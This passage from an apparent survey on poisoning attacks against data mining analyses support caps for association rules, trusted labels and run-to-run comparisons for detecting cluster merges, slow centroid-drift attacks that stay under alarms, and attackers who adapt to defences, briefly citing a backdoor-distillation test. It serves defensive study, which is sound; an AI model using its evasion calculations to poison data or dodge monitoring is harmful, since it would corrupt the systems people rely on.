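The cap forces the rival to open many accounts, but it also discards 60% of the honest data, so he needs fewer fake orders. It makes planting the rule more expensive only if an account costs at least about 1.5 times as much as an order. Cao and colleagues cited prices of up to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. If he pays $0.50 per account and $5 per fake order, the cap helps him by cutting his total cost from about $2,750 to $1,210.

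The shop can avoid most of this loss by counting accounts instead of discarding baskets. The support of A and B is then the share of accounts that have ever bought both in one basket. If 300 accounts have bought A and 18 of them have bought both, the rival needs 405 accounts. The change now pays off even if an account costs only about 0.36 times as much as an order. However, it alters the meaning of the rule, because a customer who buys the pair every week counts the same as one who bought it once.

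Neither version stops an account from submitting one very large basket. At a minimum support of 1%, 41 fake accounts with the same 20 new products would still make about a million itemsets frequent in the data of a shop with 4,000 real customers. The shop could count at most ten products per basket, which would reduce the number of itemsets to 1,023 if all the fake baskets kept the same ten. But the receipts from the Belgian supermarket listed 10.3 products on average, so this limit would cut many genuine baskets short.

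Making accounts more expensive for attackers helps in every case. For example, a shop can count only accounts that have paid for and kept an order, but it then ignores new customers for a while.

### Trusted labels and earlier runs

A few records of known origin can reveal that clusters have been merged. If an antivirus analyst knows that two samples belong to different families and the algorithm puts them in one cluster, the clustering is wrong. One trusted sample per family is enough to detect a complete merger of known families, but not mergers involving families that nobody has labelled yet.

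Obfuscation takes more labels to detect, because only a few records are in the wrong place. Suppose ten card thieves hide in a cluster of 1,000 students, and the bank can determine whether a customer is a thief by investigating. If it checks 100 random members, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one thief. It has to check about 260 for a 95% chance. Finding one thief doesn't reveal the other nine, though it may show the bank what to look for.

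The analyst can also compare the clusters with those from an earlier run, using the distance d on the records that appear in both. A bridge tends to stand out because it has no effect until the last gap closes, and then it merges two whole clusters at once. The analyst can then search the records added since the last run for the points that connected them.

A slow attack may never cause a visible jump. If the alarm sounds when a centroid moves by more than $1 in a week, an attacker can move it by 90 cents a week and shift it by $18 in 20 weeks. Comparing each run with a fixed, trusted one would reveal this, but it would also raise false alarms as real customers change their habits. If the attack began before the trusted run, that run is no use as a reference.

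### Attackers who know the defence

A guarantee proved for worst-case points holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, as long as the attack meets the proof's assumptions. This is the main advantage of trimming and other methods with such guarantees.

Experiments often test defences against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. In 2025, Zheng and Li tested convex clustering by shifting five values by the same amount, without searching for the most harmful changes. AnDarwin's simulated attacker didn't try to evade the classifier, and the 2026 test of distillation against backdoors used a trigger that the attacker hadn't adapted to it. By contrast, the planted documents in *CamoDocs* were designed to avoid forming a cluster, and the filter failed. RUC, the add-on for deep clustering, also failed when the attacker could query the defended network. Zhao and colleagues (2026)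 report the best recent result against attacks designed for the defence, but it concerns randomised reports of single items.

The figures above for account caps, random checks and comparisons with earlier runs are calculations, not test results. An attacker who knows about a cap can buy more accounts, and one who knows about weekly comparisons can slow down. Random checks are harder to evade because the attacker can't know which records the analyst will pick. The bank's 65% chance of finding a thief stays the same even if all ten thieves know about the checks, as long as an investigation reveals the truth.
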